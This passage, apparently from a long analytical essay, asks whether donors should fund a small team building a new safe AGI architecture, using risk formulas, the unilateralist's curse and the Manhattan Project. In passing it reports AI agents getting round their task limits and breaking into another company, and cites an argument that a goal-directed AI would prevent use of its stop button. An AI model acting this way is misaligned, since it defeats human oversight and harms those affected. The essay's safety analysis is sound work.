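A successful demonstration would also show rivals what to copy. They would want the part that makes the system capable and might leave out the rest. Something similar has already happened. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a method for training AI on human preferences as part of their alignment work. It made language models better behaved but also much easier to sell, and it became one of the techniques that turned them into products like ChatGPT.

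A copied design might be harder to keep safe than the original. Bengio told the podcast host Wiblin in April 2026 that he now believes LawZero's honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. If he is right, another company could build the agent and leave out the guardrail, especially if the guardrail kept blocking things customers wanted.

Secrecy would slow the copying but might not prevent it. In late 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing information with an outside safety organisation. They denied being the source of a news article about OpenAI's "new, less monitorable architectures", as Engadget described them in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Whoever the source was, information about those architectures had reached journalists from a company with far more security staff than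 the engineers would have. Even if rivals learned only that a new kind of system works, they would know it was worth trying to build one.

The harm would be smaller if the feature that made the system safer also made it more capable. If LawZero's converted data, which record who claimed what, turned out to make predictions more accurate, a rival would want to copy the conversion and would get some of the honesty too. A rival would have no such reason to keep a filter that only blocks dangerous outputs. A donor should worry about any safety feature that a rival could remove without losing anything.

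### Confidence nobody has earned

People who believe a system is safe will give it more access and watch it less. A company can benefit from claiming that its system is safe even when the claim isn't true. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* lists what a laboratory gains by looking serious about safety: idealistic recruits, influence with politicians, and easier sales to consumers.

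The dropped pledge is a fairly clear case, because some outsiders had relied on it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi examined how far Anthropic had broken its promises. Yudkowsky said he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, and asked people to notice that he had been right to call it empty. A commenter there reasonably asked where Yudkowsky had said so in advance.

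The thirty engineers would be claiming more than Anthropic did, since they would be calling the design itself safe. That could encourage the mistake *The factory gate fallacy* describes, which is believing that a system's safety is settled before it leaves its developer. A predictor that is safe behind its guardrail may be dangerous in a customer's software, and the customer may have bought it because it was called safe.

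A claim does much less of this damage if outsiders can check it. LawZero has published its assumptions and many of the ways its argument could fail. A reader of its paper is unlikely to become complacent, but someone who hears only that LawZero builds "safe-by-design AI" might become so.

### Climbing higher before the fall

Even safety measures that work can do harm, according to Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*. They ask the reader to imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her to climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. Anyone who gives it to her turns a few broken bones into a death. The three philosophers think AI may be in the same situation, and their argument has four premises:

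1. The AI will fail at some point. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful you expect the AI to be when it first fails, the worse you should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of the AI at its first failure.
4. If you expect an action to make things worse, you shouldn't do it.

Suppose a system's power is 1 in its first year, 2 in its second and so on, and its first failure does damage equal to the square of its power. If it has a 50 per cent chance of failing each year, the expected damage is 6. A safety measure that cuts the yearly chance to 25 per cent raises the expected damage to 28, because the first failure tends to come later, when the system is more powerful.

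The result changes if safety keeps improving. If the chance of failure starts at 25 per cent and halves every year, the system has about a 58 per cent chance of never failing, and the expected damage drops to about 2. So the argument depends heavily on the first premise. Cappelen and colleagues accept that someone could avoid its conclusion by showing that safety can improve faster than danger grows, but they doubt that it can. Safety measures depend on fallible people and devices. Near-perfect safety also requires very fine control, while almost any misuse of a powerful system does damage. And if safety and danger were evenly matched, danger would sometimes get ahead by chance, and the later this happened, the worse the results would be.

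The philosophers' argument is most convincing against patches to a design that is bound to fail, so the engineers might cite it against the laboratories. But it could also apply to LawZero's immediate product, a guardrail for other companies' agents. If the guardrail stops the small accidents, companies may trust their agents with power grids and laboratories, and the first accident it misses could be enormous. Nobody died in the July 2026 attack, so it wouldn't count as a failure by the philosophers' definition, but it alarmed people while the agents were still weak enough to stop. A good guardrail might have prevented both the attack and the alarm.

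The argument is harder to apply to the engineers' own AGI, because they deny that their design is bound to fail. They may be wrong, and people would still have to write the code, set the thresholds and operate the off switch. But this only makes failure possible, and the argument holds only if failure is certain or nearly certain.

Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge another limit to the argument in a footnote. If the damage has a maximum, the argument works only until a failure could cause that much damage. Extinction may be close enough to a maximum, though they mention that an AI could also torture people forever. Once a laboratory has a system able to kill everyone, making it safer can't make a failure much worse. And if abilities jump suddenly, as Yudkowsky expected in 2008, there may be no harmless early failure for a safety measure to prevent.

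The engineers might also say that the laboratories will keep developing more capable AI whatever the engineers do. The philosophers discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. You should obviously save it, even though the first attack will then be on the town, which is larger. But the philosophers accept that the overall effect of AI safety measures is more complicated, because nobody can be sure that the worst will happen anyway, and because AI that seems safe could attract more funding and bring the disaster forward.

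### People and money

Thirty engineers who could build a new kind of AGI would be useful almost anywhere in AI safety. Some might otherwise be testing models or improving the monitoring that OpenAI failed to use in July. How much other safety work would suffer depends a good deal on whom the project hires. Hiring someone who makes a laboratory's models more capable might even reduce the danger, but hiring someone who monitors the laboratory's agents by reading their transcripts probably wouldn't.

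Bengio (2026) asked researchers to make this kind of move in an open letter, "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies", published in the newsletter Transformer on 8 October 2026. He addressed it to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He wrote that he had ignored warnings for years because he needed to believe that his own work was harmless. He thinks the companies' safety teams aren't slowing a dangerous race enough. He also rejects each American company's argument that it must win because only it would use AGI morally. He wrote that LawZero had a plan to raise billions more, but lacked time and people.

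His letter came after several well-publicised departures. Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic in September, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that important staff who stayed had publicly endorsed his view. David Robinson, who ran the preparation of OpenAI's safety reports, left because he thought the leading companies needed a different culture, according to Delo's Slovenian news report *Podjetja UI niso niti približno dovolj previdna*.

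Bengio accepts that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public doesn't have. An earlier commenter on *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked at OpenAI / Anthropic / Deepmind worked on safety?* thought it far from obvious that safety research at large companies is only ceremonial, and valued having safety researchers who can see what is going on inside. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of its next model after its own researchers raised concerns during testing. This gives the argument for staying some support, because if those researchers had already left, someone else would have had to notice the problems.

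In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin wants staff to object loudly from inside and sometimes to quit and speak out. He thinks this works partly because companies fear losing talented people. Bengio's appeal therefore has some value even to researchers who ignore it, because a company will take their objections more seriously if they have somewhere else to go.

Staying inside a laboratory to sound the alarm has limits too. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* doubts this plan because laboratories will reserve the most important information for senior staff, an employee gets only one chance, and the evidence would have to be very clear. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed said they had acted within the working norms of the time and that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI said the researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information.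 Whichever account is right, other employees now have a reason to be careful about whom they talk to.

I don't think Bengio's appeal settles what any particular researcher should do. Someone who can stop a dangerous release may do more good by staying, while someone whose warnings have no effect may do more at LawZero or at METR, where Benton went. Bengio also has an interest in the appeal because he is recruiting. He says that LawZero answers to no shareholders and is running its own race, but a supporter of OpenAI could have said the same about OpenAI in 2015. LawZero has so far avoided the commercial race by relying largely on public money and aiming to build a guardrail first, but it still has to find the billions the project would need.

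### Power in the project's hands

If the engineers succeed completely, they will own the first AGI. They may also need it to restrain other people's AGIs, which would let a few dozen people and their donors decide what everyone else may build. In September 2026, Altman named this as one of the two great dangers of AI, alongside loss of control. He wrote that one person or company using a very powerful AI to press its worldview on everyone else could produce "extremely dystopian" results. Desmarais quotes Altman's remark that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things". Altman proposes sharing the technology so widely that nobody has the ring.

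In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) also raises a safety concern. He says medicine and aviation improved because many talented people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes, and he fears that a closed frontier will lose this scrutiny. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also says that competition helps prevent the concentration of power.

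But these remedies make the other dangers worse. Sharing the design widely lets careless developers copy it, and more competition gives everyone a reason to hurry. The engineers would have to choose which danger to accept, and a team that believes only its own AGI is safe will be strongly tempted to keep control.

The laboratories' record also gives reason to doubt any promise by the project's developers to hand control to a public body. OpenAI promises in its charter to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", but just two of the company's eleven directors now serve only the non-profit. Wiblin reports that Anthropic, which publicly supports regulation, privately circulated a draft American law that would make it very hard for the government to halt the training of a model. Under the draft, the Commerce Secretary would have to prove to a single federal court that the risk was imminent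 and that nothing less restrictive would work, and any order to halt training would expire after 45 days.

A donor could reduce this danger by funding the project only if an outside body has the power to stop it, under terms the engineers can't rewrite on their own. Anthropic's promise to pause had no such protection.

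## Weighing the need against the costs

An outside body with the power to stop the project would need some way of deciding when to use it, and a donor faces much the same decision before the project starts. A simple calculation compares the chance of catastrophe with the project and without it. It takes three numbers:

- p is the probability of the need.
- s is the chance that the project succeeds, and so prevents the catastrophe, if it is needed.
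- h is the risk of catastrophe that the project adds if it is not needed.

When the need exists, only the project can prevent the catastrophe, so without the project the chance of catastrophe is p. With the project, catastrophe can happen in two ways. Either the world needs the project and it fails, or the world doesn't need it and it causes a catastrophe itself. The total chance is

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)h

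This is lower than p when

p·s > (1 − p)·h

Adding p·h to both sides and dividing by h + s gives the break-even point:

p > h / (h + s)

Only the ratio of h to s matters here. If s is four times h, the need has to be more than 20 per cent likely, whether s and h are 2 per cent and 0.5 per cent or 20 per cent and 5 per cent.

The size of the catastrophe cancels out of the formula because it appears on both sides. Some supporters of the Singularity Institute argued that, given the stakes, even an infinitesimal chance that the institute was right justified a donation. Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), rejected this argument and noted that prominent people at the institute seemed to reject it too. One reason to reject it is that extinction is equally bad whether the project causes it or fails to prevent it, so under the formula a tiny s can justify the project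 only if h is also tiny.

### An illustrative case

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a donor thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that others will build AGI, a 50 per cent chance that it will then be catastrophically unsafe and impossible to fix in time, and a 75 per cent chance that nothing else would then prevent the harm. Multiplying these gives p = 30 per cent.

Suppose also that the thirty engineers must meet six independent requirements and have a 70 per cent chance of meeting each. They then have a 12 per cent chance of meeting all six. If they do, suppose they have a 17 per cent chance of finishing in time, so s is about 2 per cent. Let h be 0.5 per cent, to cover everything from the engineers building an unsafe AGI themselves to a rival carelessly copying their work.

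The project then removes 0.6 percentage points of risk (30 per cent of 2) and adds 0.35 (70 per cent of 0.5). Total risk falls by 0.25 points, from 30 per cent to 29.75. If 400 worlds like this one each had such a project, on average one more would avoid catastrophe.

The break-even point is 20 per cent, so the project passes. If h were 1 per cent instead of 0.5, the break-even point would be 33 per cent and the project would fail, and nobody can estimate h to within a factor of two. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, proposes a safety margin for this kind of error. He thinks nobody should impose a serious risk on others for a benefit only 1.1 times as large as the harm, though one ten times as large might be enough. In the example the ratio is about 1.7. For it to reach ten with the other values unchanged, either h would have to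 be below 0.09 per cent or the need would have to be more than 71 per cent likely.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the need as all or nothing, but a project can also help in a world that doesn't strictly need it. For example, the engineers' published results might cut the chance of catastrophe on the default path from 20 per cent to 15. A fuller calculation would list several scenarios, estimate how much the project changes the risk in each, and weight each change by how likely its scenario is.

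It also has no term for what else the money could do. Suppose the donor could instead pay for better monitoring at the laboratories, and this lowered the second probability in the example from 50 per cent to 49. Then p would fall by 0.6 percentage points, from 30 per cent to 29.4, which is more than twice the reduction the project achieves.

The project might also crowd out other remedies, by making legislators complacent or by hiring people who would have fixed the laboratories' models. If it raised the chance that every other remedy fails from 75 per cent to 76, the total risk would be about 0.14 percentage points higher than if nobody had started the project. A donor can't measure an effect that small, but it would make an otherwise useful project harmful.

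### The need is likeliest where safety is hardest

The main weakness of the worked example is that it estimates p and s as though they were independent. The second condition is true mostly when making an AGI safe is too hard for the richest laboratories to do in time, and the engineers would then face a very hard problem too.

Suppose that in such a world their chance of meeting each requirement is 55 per cent instead of 70. The chance of meeting all six falls to about 3 per cent, and s falls to about 0.5 per cent. The project now removes only 0.15 points of risk and still adds 0.35, so total risk rises by 0.2 points. With these figures, the need would have to be more than 50 per cent likely to justify the project. The project becomes harmful on balance when the chance of meeting each requirement drops below about 64 per cent, which is not far below the original 70.

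Suppose safety is equally likely to be easy or hard, and the engineers' chance of success is 3.5 per cent if it is easy and 0.5 per cent if it is hard. Their average chance is 2 per cent, the same as in the first calculation. But if safety is easy, the laboratories will repair their own systems and nobody will need the engineers. The right figure for s is therefore 0.5 per cent, their chance of success if safety is hard, and using the average would overstate it.

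The engineers can reasonably reply that the laboratories might fail because their particular design is hard to make safe, as in Byrnes's unfixable case, and that a different design could avoid the difficulty. This is the best reason for choosing a new architecture, and it would weaken the link between p and s. A donor can test it by asking which of the laboratories' difficulties the new design avoids and which it shares. A system that is never rewarded for results in the world would avoid the training that taught OpenAI's agents to get round the limits of their tasks. But if it were still a large neural network, its makers might understand its inner workings no better than OpenAI understands those of its models. No design makes it easier to keep secrets or to stop other people from building AGI later.

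The risk a project adds also depends on how many others there are. If each AGI project has an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, one more adds about 1.8 percentage points of risk when there are twenty others, 3 points when there are ten, and the full 5 if nobody else is building. So a treaty that ended the other projects would make the safer project both unnecessary and more harmful to continue.

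### Comparing one route with another

A commenter on *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, a 2010 forum post about the Singularity Institute, did a related calculation. The commenter imagined well-meaning people in a race to build an AI powerful enough to protect humanity from any later one. They can work out a formal theory of friendliness first, or they can take some other promising route. For each route, the commenter multiplied two probabilities:

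chance of winning by that route × chance of a good outcome after winning that way

This product corresponds to s, calculated separately for each route. The commenter thought the formal route was many orders of magnitude less likely to win, and that a well-chosen alternative, if it won, had more than a 1 per cent chance of turning out well. A perfect theory can improve on 1 per cent by a factor of at most 100. If the formal route is more than 100 times less likely to win, it is therefore the worse choice, however safe its AI would be.

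The replies were mostly about the 1 per cent. One person argued that there are huge numbers of possible minds and that one picked at random would probably have values contrary to ours. The commenter answered that programmers don't pick minds at random. The other side cited a well-known, possibly apocryphal story about a neural network that seemed to have learned to distinguish two kinds of tank but had actually learned to distinguish times of day, because the photographs of each kind were taken at a different time. The commenter accepted that software has bugs but said that, to push the chance below 1 per cent, bugs would have to defeat every safeguard, including emergency stop buttons, more than 99 per cent of the time. Someone replied that a goal-directed intelligence would make sure nobody could press the button.

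The comparison is useful because it requires the engineers to state what they gain from the new architecture. If an ordinary design would double their chance of finishing in time, the new architecture would be the better route only if it was more than twice as likely to be safe. They will probably say it is, since they think the ordinary design is almost certain to be unsafe. But the comparison includes only the cases in which the team wins. A route that improves the team's chance of winning by making everybody hurry could leave the world worse off whenever the team loses.

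### Whether this team can do it

In May and June 2011, Karnofsky debated the value of the institute's work with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped found Skype and supported the institute (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster "in double digits". He compared humanity to a patient with a terminal disease, for whom even badly timed research is much better than doing nothing. Karnofsky said the question was "whether this team, at this time, is capable of building tools" that would help.

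Tallinn also compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei thought this assumed too much, because there might be no bomb, or it might look quite different from what they expected, and the steps they thought would defuse it might be the most likely to set it off. Karnofsky added that people can know too little about bombs for their ideas to help the bomb squad when it arrives. Tallinn replied that intelligence was obviously explosive, so the burden of proof lay with anyone who said the institute's work could not be useful.

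In the formula's terms, Tallinn argued for a high p, Karnofsky doubted s, and Amodei worried about h. Tallinn could be right about the danger without having shown anything about the team. His patient is also a special case, since someone certain to die loses little by trying an unproven cure. If p is 30 per cent, the patient has a 70 per cent chance of being healthy, and the cure itself might kill them.

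Karnofsky wanted evidence of the institute's ability and saw few of the technical credentials or accomplishments he would expect. He suggested that if the institute had unusual insight into intelligence, it should be able to produce something useful along the way, such as better speech recognition or translation. Tallinn said this was like requiring a cure for a terminal disease to have some other application. He could vouch from his own contact with the staff that they were very intelligent and immersed in the problem. Karnofsky's test still seems right, because a working by-product is evidence that outsiders can check. The engineers could provide similar evidence by building a small system that did something better than an ordinary one.

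Much of the exchange was about Karnofsky's forecast. He expected people using narrower AI tools to overtake the institute's research before anyone built AGI. If AGI came first, he expected it to resemble Google Maps, calculating the best course of action and reporting it to a person who would decide. Tallinn restated this as near-certainty that the first AGI would take that form, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind. He gave the combination less than a 10 per cent chance because it had "too many ANDs", and probably less than 1 per cent after considering other evidence. Karnofsky said this wasn't exactly his position. He had earlier made a similar complaint about the institute, that its work would matter only if AGI arrived suddenly and was a program that rewrote itself. The case for a safe-architecture project requires at least as many things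 to be true together, since it has three conditions for the need, six requirements for a solution, and a deadline.

The evidence since then is partial, but it supports Tallinn's view of the danger more than his confidence in the people working on it. Karnofsky expected people not to connect such a system to anything that acts until they were very confident it was safe, but companies now sell AI agents, and OpenAI's broke into another company in July 2026. Tallinn had warned that a trivial extra program could turn a predictor into something that pursues a goal, which is now a standard objection to Scientist AI. However, Yudkowsky and Soares later judged their own alignment research a failure, so Karnofsky had good reason to doubt the team.

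### The chance that a launch goes wrong

A year after the exchange, Karnofsky imagined that the institute had finished a vastly superhuman AGI, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked a seemingly airtight formal argument for its safety. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90 per cent if the institute switched it on. He argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and this one would have had none. He quoted Wei Dai's comment that mistakes still turn up in proofs of cryptographic security after decades of research. Karnofsky's estimate was for an AGI that acts by itself, and he thought one that only gave advice would be far safer.

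His estimate can go into the formula. Let L be the chance that the engineers launch an AGI, whether or not the world needs it, and f the chance that a launch ends in catastrophe. If launches were the only source of added risk, then s = L(1 − f) and h = L·f. The break-even point is

h / (h + s) = L·f / L = f

A launch therefore lowers the risk only if it is more likely to be needed than to fail. On Karnofsky's estimate, the chance that it is needed would have to be above 90 per cent.

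The illustrative case sets h at 0.5 per cent, which assumes a lot of restraint from the engineers. They finish in time in 17 per cent of cases, and in 88 per cent of those they have left something unsolved. If each of those systems would cause a catastrophe when switched on, the engineers would have to notice the problem and keep the system off in about 97 per cent of these cases to hold h to 0.5 per cent.

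### When anyone can decide alone

The engineers could be honest, careful and unbiased and still start a project that nobody should start. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why. Suppose five groups are each considering the same harmful project, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it would do good. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

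1 − (1 − 0.1)^5 = 41 per cent

The most optimistic group decides for everybody, which is a problem even though none of the groups is selfish or biased. In the paper's model, each agent's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. An agent acts if its estimate is positive. If the true value is −1, a single agent wrongly acts about 16 per cent of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts is about 50 per cent.

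Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016) writes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winning bidder may have paid more than all the other bidders think the item is worth. A rational bidder allows for this by asking what the item is probably worth if nobody else was willing to pay as much. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who could act alone should make a similar adjustment. In one version of their model, a single agent should act whenever its estimate is above zero, but each of two agents should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate is above 1.

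They also suggest sharing information before deciding, or deferring to a law, a custom or a majority vote while continuing to disagree. But if only those able to carry out the project vote, the result leaves out people who never developed the ability because they thought the project was a bad idea. A panel judging the engineers' proposal should therefore include safety researchers who considered starting such a project and decided against it.

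The same problem affects donors. A project that nine donors have turned down can still go ahead if a tenth funds it, so the tenth should find out who refused and why.

The model fits imperfectly because it assumes that the action has the same value whoever takes it, whereas a good team's project is worth more than a bad one's. It also assumes independent errors, but groups that have read the same essays will tend to make the same mistakes. If all five groups always erred together, the chance of a wrong decision would be only 10 per cent, but a wrong decision would start five projects.

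History gives some reason to worry less about the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the record doesn't clearly support deferring to the group. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably would have disagreed. They reply that people may remember the successes better, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. According to *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, the curse doesn't affect all agents. That is consistent with Bostrom and colleagues' paper, where agents who allow for the chance that they are wrong avoid most of the damage.

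Most mavericks people now admire took risks whose harms others could have corrected. Someone building AGI may be more like Thomas Austin, who brought a few rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting. He expected them to do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

One party acting alone can also block something good. If a treaty needs five countries and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, the treaty again has a 41 per cent chance of failing. In this case, the curse makes the project more likely to be needed.

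### The race against a German bomb

Bostrom and colleagues' examples include the physicist Joseph Rotblat, whose story is also the best-known case of people building a dangerous technology to stop someone worse from having it first. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was already working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which started the British project.

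His fear was reasonable. Scientists in Germany had been the first to split uranium, and the country still had Werner Heisenberg. Many people thought Germany might be as much as two years ahead, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Makhijani, who talked to Rotblat about it decades later, writes that the scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, above all to get the bomb before Hitler did.

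The fear peaked in mid-1942. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that Germany could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. He had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed the Germans knew what the Americans knew. His warning also supported a faster American programme, which he wanted anyway. The Germans understood the possibilities, but at about the same time they decided a bomb would take too much effort and stopped giving it priority.

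By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German nuclear programme was making no real progress. (*Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects* discusses a claim that a British spy had reported the German decision in 1942, but calls the evidence thin.) General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, wrote in January 1944 that he couldn't accept the British conclusion as final while there was a definite possibility that it was wrong.

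The Alsos mission settled the question. Its scientists and intelligence officers moved into captured territory alongside the Allied armies and seized documents, laboratories and German physicists. At Strasbourg in November 1944, eight months before the first American test, they found what Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, later called "irrefutable documentary evidence that Germany did not have atomic weapons". His recollection appears in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. The mission kept checking until the spring of 1945. According to Time, Goudsmit later told the Senate that top German physicists had thought such weapons were "a hundred years away".

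Rotblat, who had joined the laboratory at Los Alamos, now had no reason to be there. He already had doubts. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. He had stayed because he couldn't be sure that the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut, according to the biography *Joseph Rotblat*. When he learned that they had abandoned their project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. He seems to have been the only scientist at Los Alamos who left for that reason.

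He later listed the reasons his colleagues gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or feared damaging their careers. He thought most had no moral scruples about it and were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

So in 1942 p was high enough to justify a great deal, but by late 1944 it was close to zero and the project continued for other purposes. Saunders concludes that a team in a race should write down in advance what would make it stop, and should keep checking how close its rivals are so that it doesn't race against a rival that isn't there.

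Groves had a point, since failing to find a German project didn't prove that there wasn't one. The engineers can check on their rivals more easily, because AI companies release their models and outsiders can test them. But they also need to know whether a laboratory will manage to repair its AGI and whether a government will act in time, and no captured document could settle either question. Looking back on his decision 40 years later, Rotblat couldn't promise that he wouldn't join again in a similar situation.

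### Funding the project in stages

The donor can pay for the early work without committing to a complete AGI. This work costs little, adds almost no risk, and can improve the estimates of both p and s.

| Stage | What the donor pays for | What permits the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Small experiments | A written argument for the design, independent estimates of the need, and small models trained in the new way and the usual way | The new models do better on dangers that the engineers named in advance, and hostile reviewers find no fatal flaw |
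| 2. Harmless demonstration | A model useful enough for laboratories to compare with their own, but too weak to cause serious damage | The measured safety tax is low enough for the project to finish in time, and the laboratories have refused to adopt the design |
| 3. Full development | Large training runs, strong security, and an outside body that can halt the work | Independent reviewers accept the safety case, people can still switch the system off, and the need is more likely than a failed launch, with a wide margin |
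| 4. Launch | First use of the AGI, in steps that people can reverse for as long as possible | Nothing later can undo a serious mistake |

The first stage matters most because few teams will be good enough. Suppose one team in fifty is excellent, with a 95 per cent chance of meeting each of the six requirements when the need is real, and the rest have a 45 per cent chance. With the other numbers from the illustrative case, an excellent team lowers the total risk by about 3.4 points and any other team raises it by about 0.3. A donor who funds teams without testing them raises the risk by about 0.23 points per team on average. If the first stage identified the excellent teams perfectly and the donor stopped the rest there, the average proposal would lower the risk by about 0.07 points. The average proposal would still lower the risk if the first stage wrongly passed one in ten of the other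 teams.

Saunders ranks the kinds of evidence a developer might offer that a system is safe. The best is a mathematical proof that the risk is impossible, followed by a theory good enough for precise estimates, but he doesn't expect AI developers to have either. Third is a safety case that the scientific community broadly accepts, combined with testing. Fourth is extensive testing that looks for danger and doesn't find any. Patching a dangerous behaviour that nobody understands ranks much lower, and he considers it unacceptably dangerous when the risk is catastrophic. A general impression that the system is probably fine ranks last. The second stage could reasonably start with some gaps in the argument, because the model in it can't hurt anyone. For a launch, the donor should insist on at least the third kind of evidence.

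Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Saunders says he could have accepted the test with overwhelming evidence that this wouldn't happen, but he thinks even a 1 in 1,000 chance would probably have been too high. A commenter corrected him, pointing out that Enrico Fermi and others kept rechecking the calculations until the day of the test. Saunders doubts that people who have spent years making something safe can think critically about its dangers, so the AGI engineers' argument would have to satisfy people who had no part in building the system.

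Reviews take time, and a project that finishes too late can't prevent anything. Suppose the reviews cut the engineers' chance of finishing in time from 17 per cent to 12. In the illustrative case, s would fall to about 1.4 per cent. But if the reviews also halved h, the project would still lower the total risk by about 0.25 points, the same as without them. The delay is therefore worth accepting if the reviews catch dangerous mistakes, but reviews that caught none would make things worse.

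A team that expects AGI too soon for four stages probably doesn't have time to build a new architecture either.

### When to stop

The rules for stopping have to exist before anyone has spent years on the project. These would be reasonable ones:

- The laboratories' repairs work. Two generations of leading models in a row, each more capable than the last, show fewer kinds of serious misbehaviour under independent testing.
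- An enforceable law or treaty stops other developers from training unsafe AGI.
- The laboratories adopt the design, or a better team is further ahead with it.
- The engineers miss a deadline for showing something they said they could show, or the safety tax turns out too high for any lead or law to cover.
- Results leak that would mainly help someone build an unsafe system.
- The project carries on past one of its own danger thresholds, or its internal critics leave and say that nobody listened.

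Any of these except the first could happen suddenly. The first is more like the German bomb, since someone can always say the danger might still be real. Groves required proof that there was no threat, and by the time he had it the war in Europe was nearly over. A donor can reverse this burden of proof by letting each grant expire on a fixed date unless an outside panel finds that the need is still likely enough to justify the next stage.

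The panel could also wrongly stop a project that the world needs. It can reduce that risk by choosing a reversible stop. For instance, the engineers could end their large training runs but keep a small group working on the theory. Saunders makes a similar suggestion for the big laboratories. He doesn't expect them to send everyone home, but they could stop making models more intelligent and work on making models of a fixed ability more reliable.

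The staff also have to be able to stop without putting their income or careers at risk. Some of Rotblat's colleagues stayed partly to protect their careers, and security officials told him not to discuss his reasons for leaving. When Saunders left OpenAI, the company was using agreements under which departing employees could lose vested shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised it. OpenAI has since taken steps to undo this. The engineers' contracts could guarantee them a year's pay if the project closes and leave them free to tell the panel and the donors what went wrong.

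A project that shuts down still has its models and unpublished results. Before the first large training run, the donor and the engineers should agree on who will hold them, which to publish because they mainly help with safety, and which to destroy.
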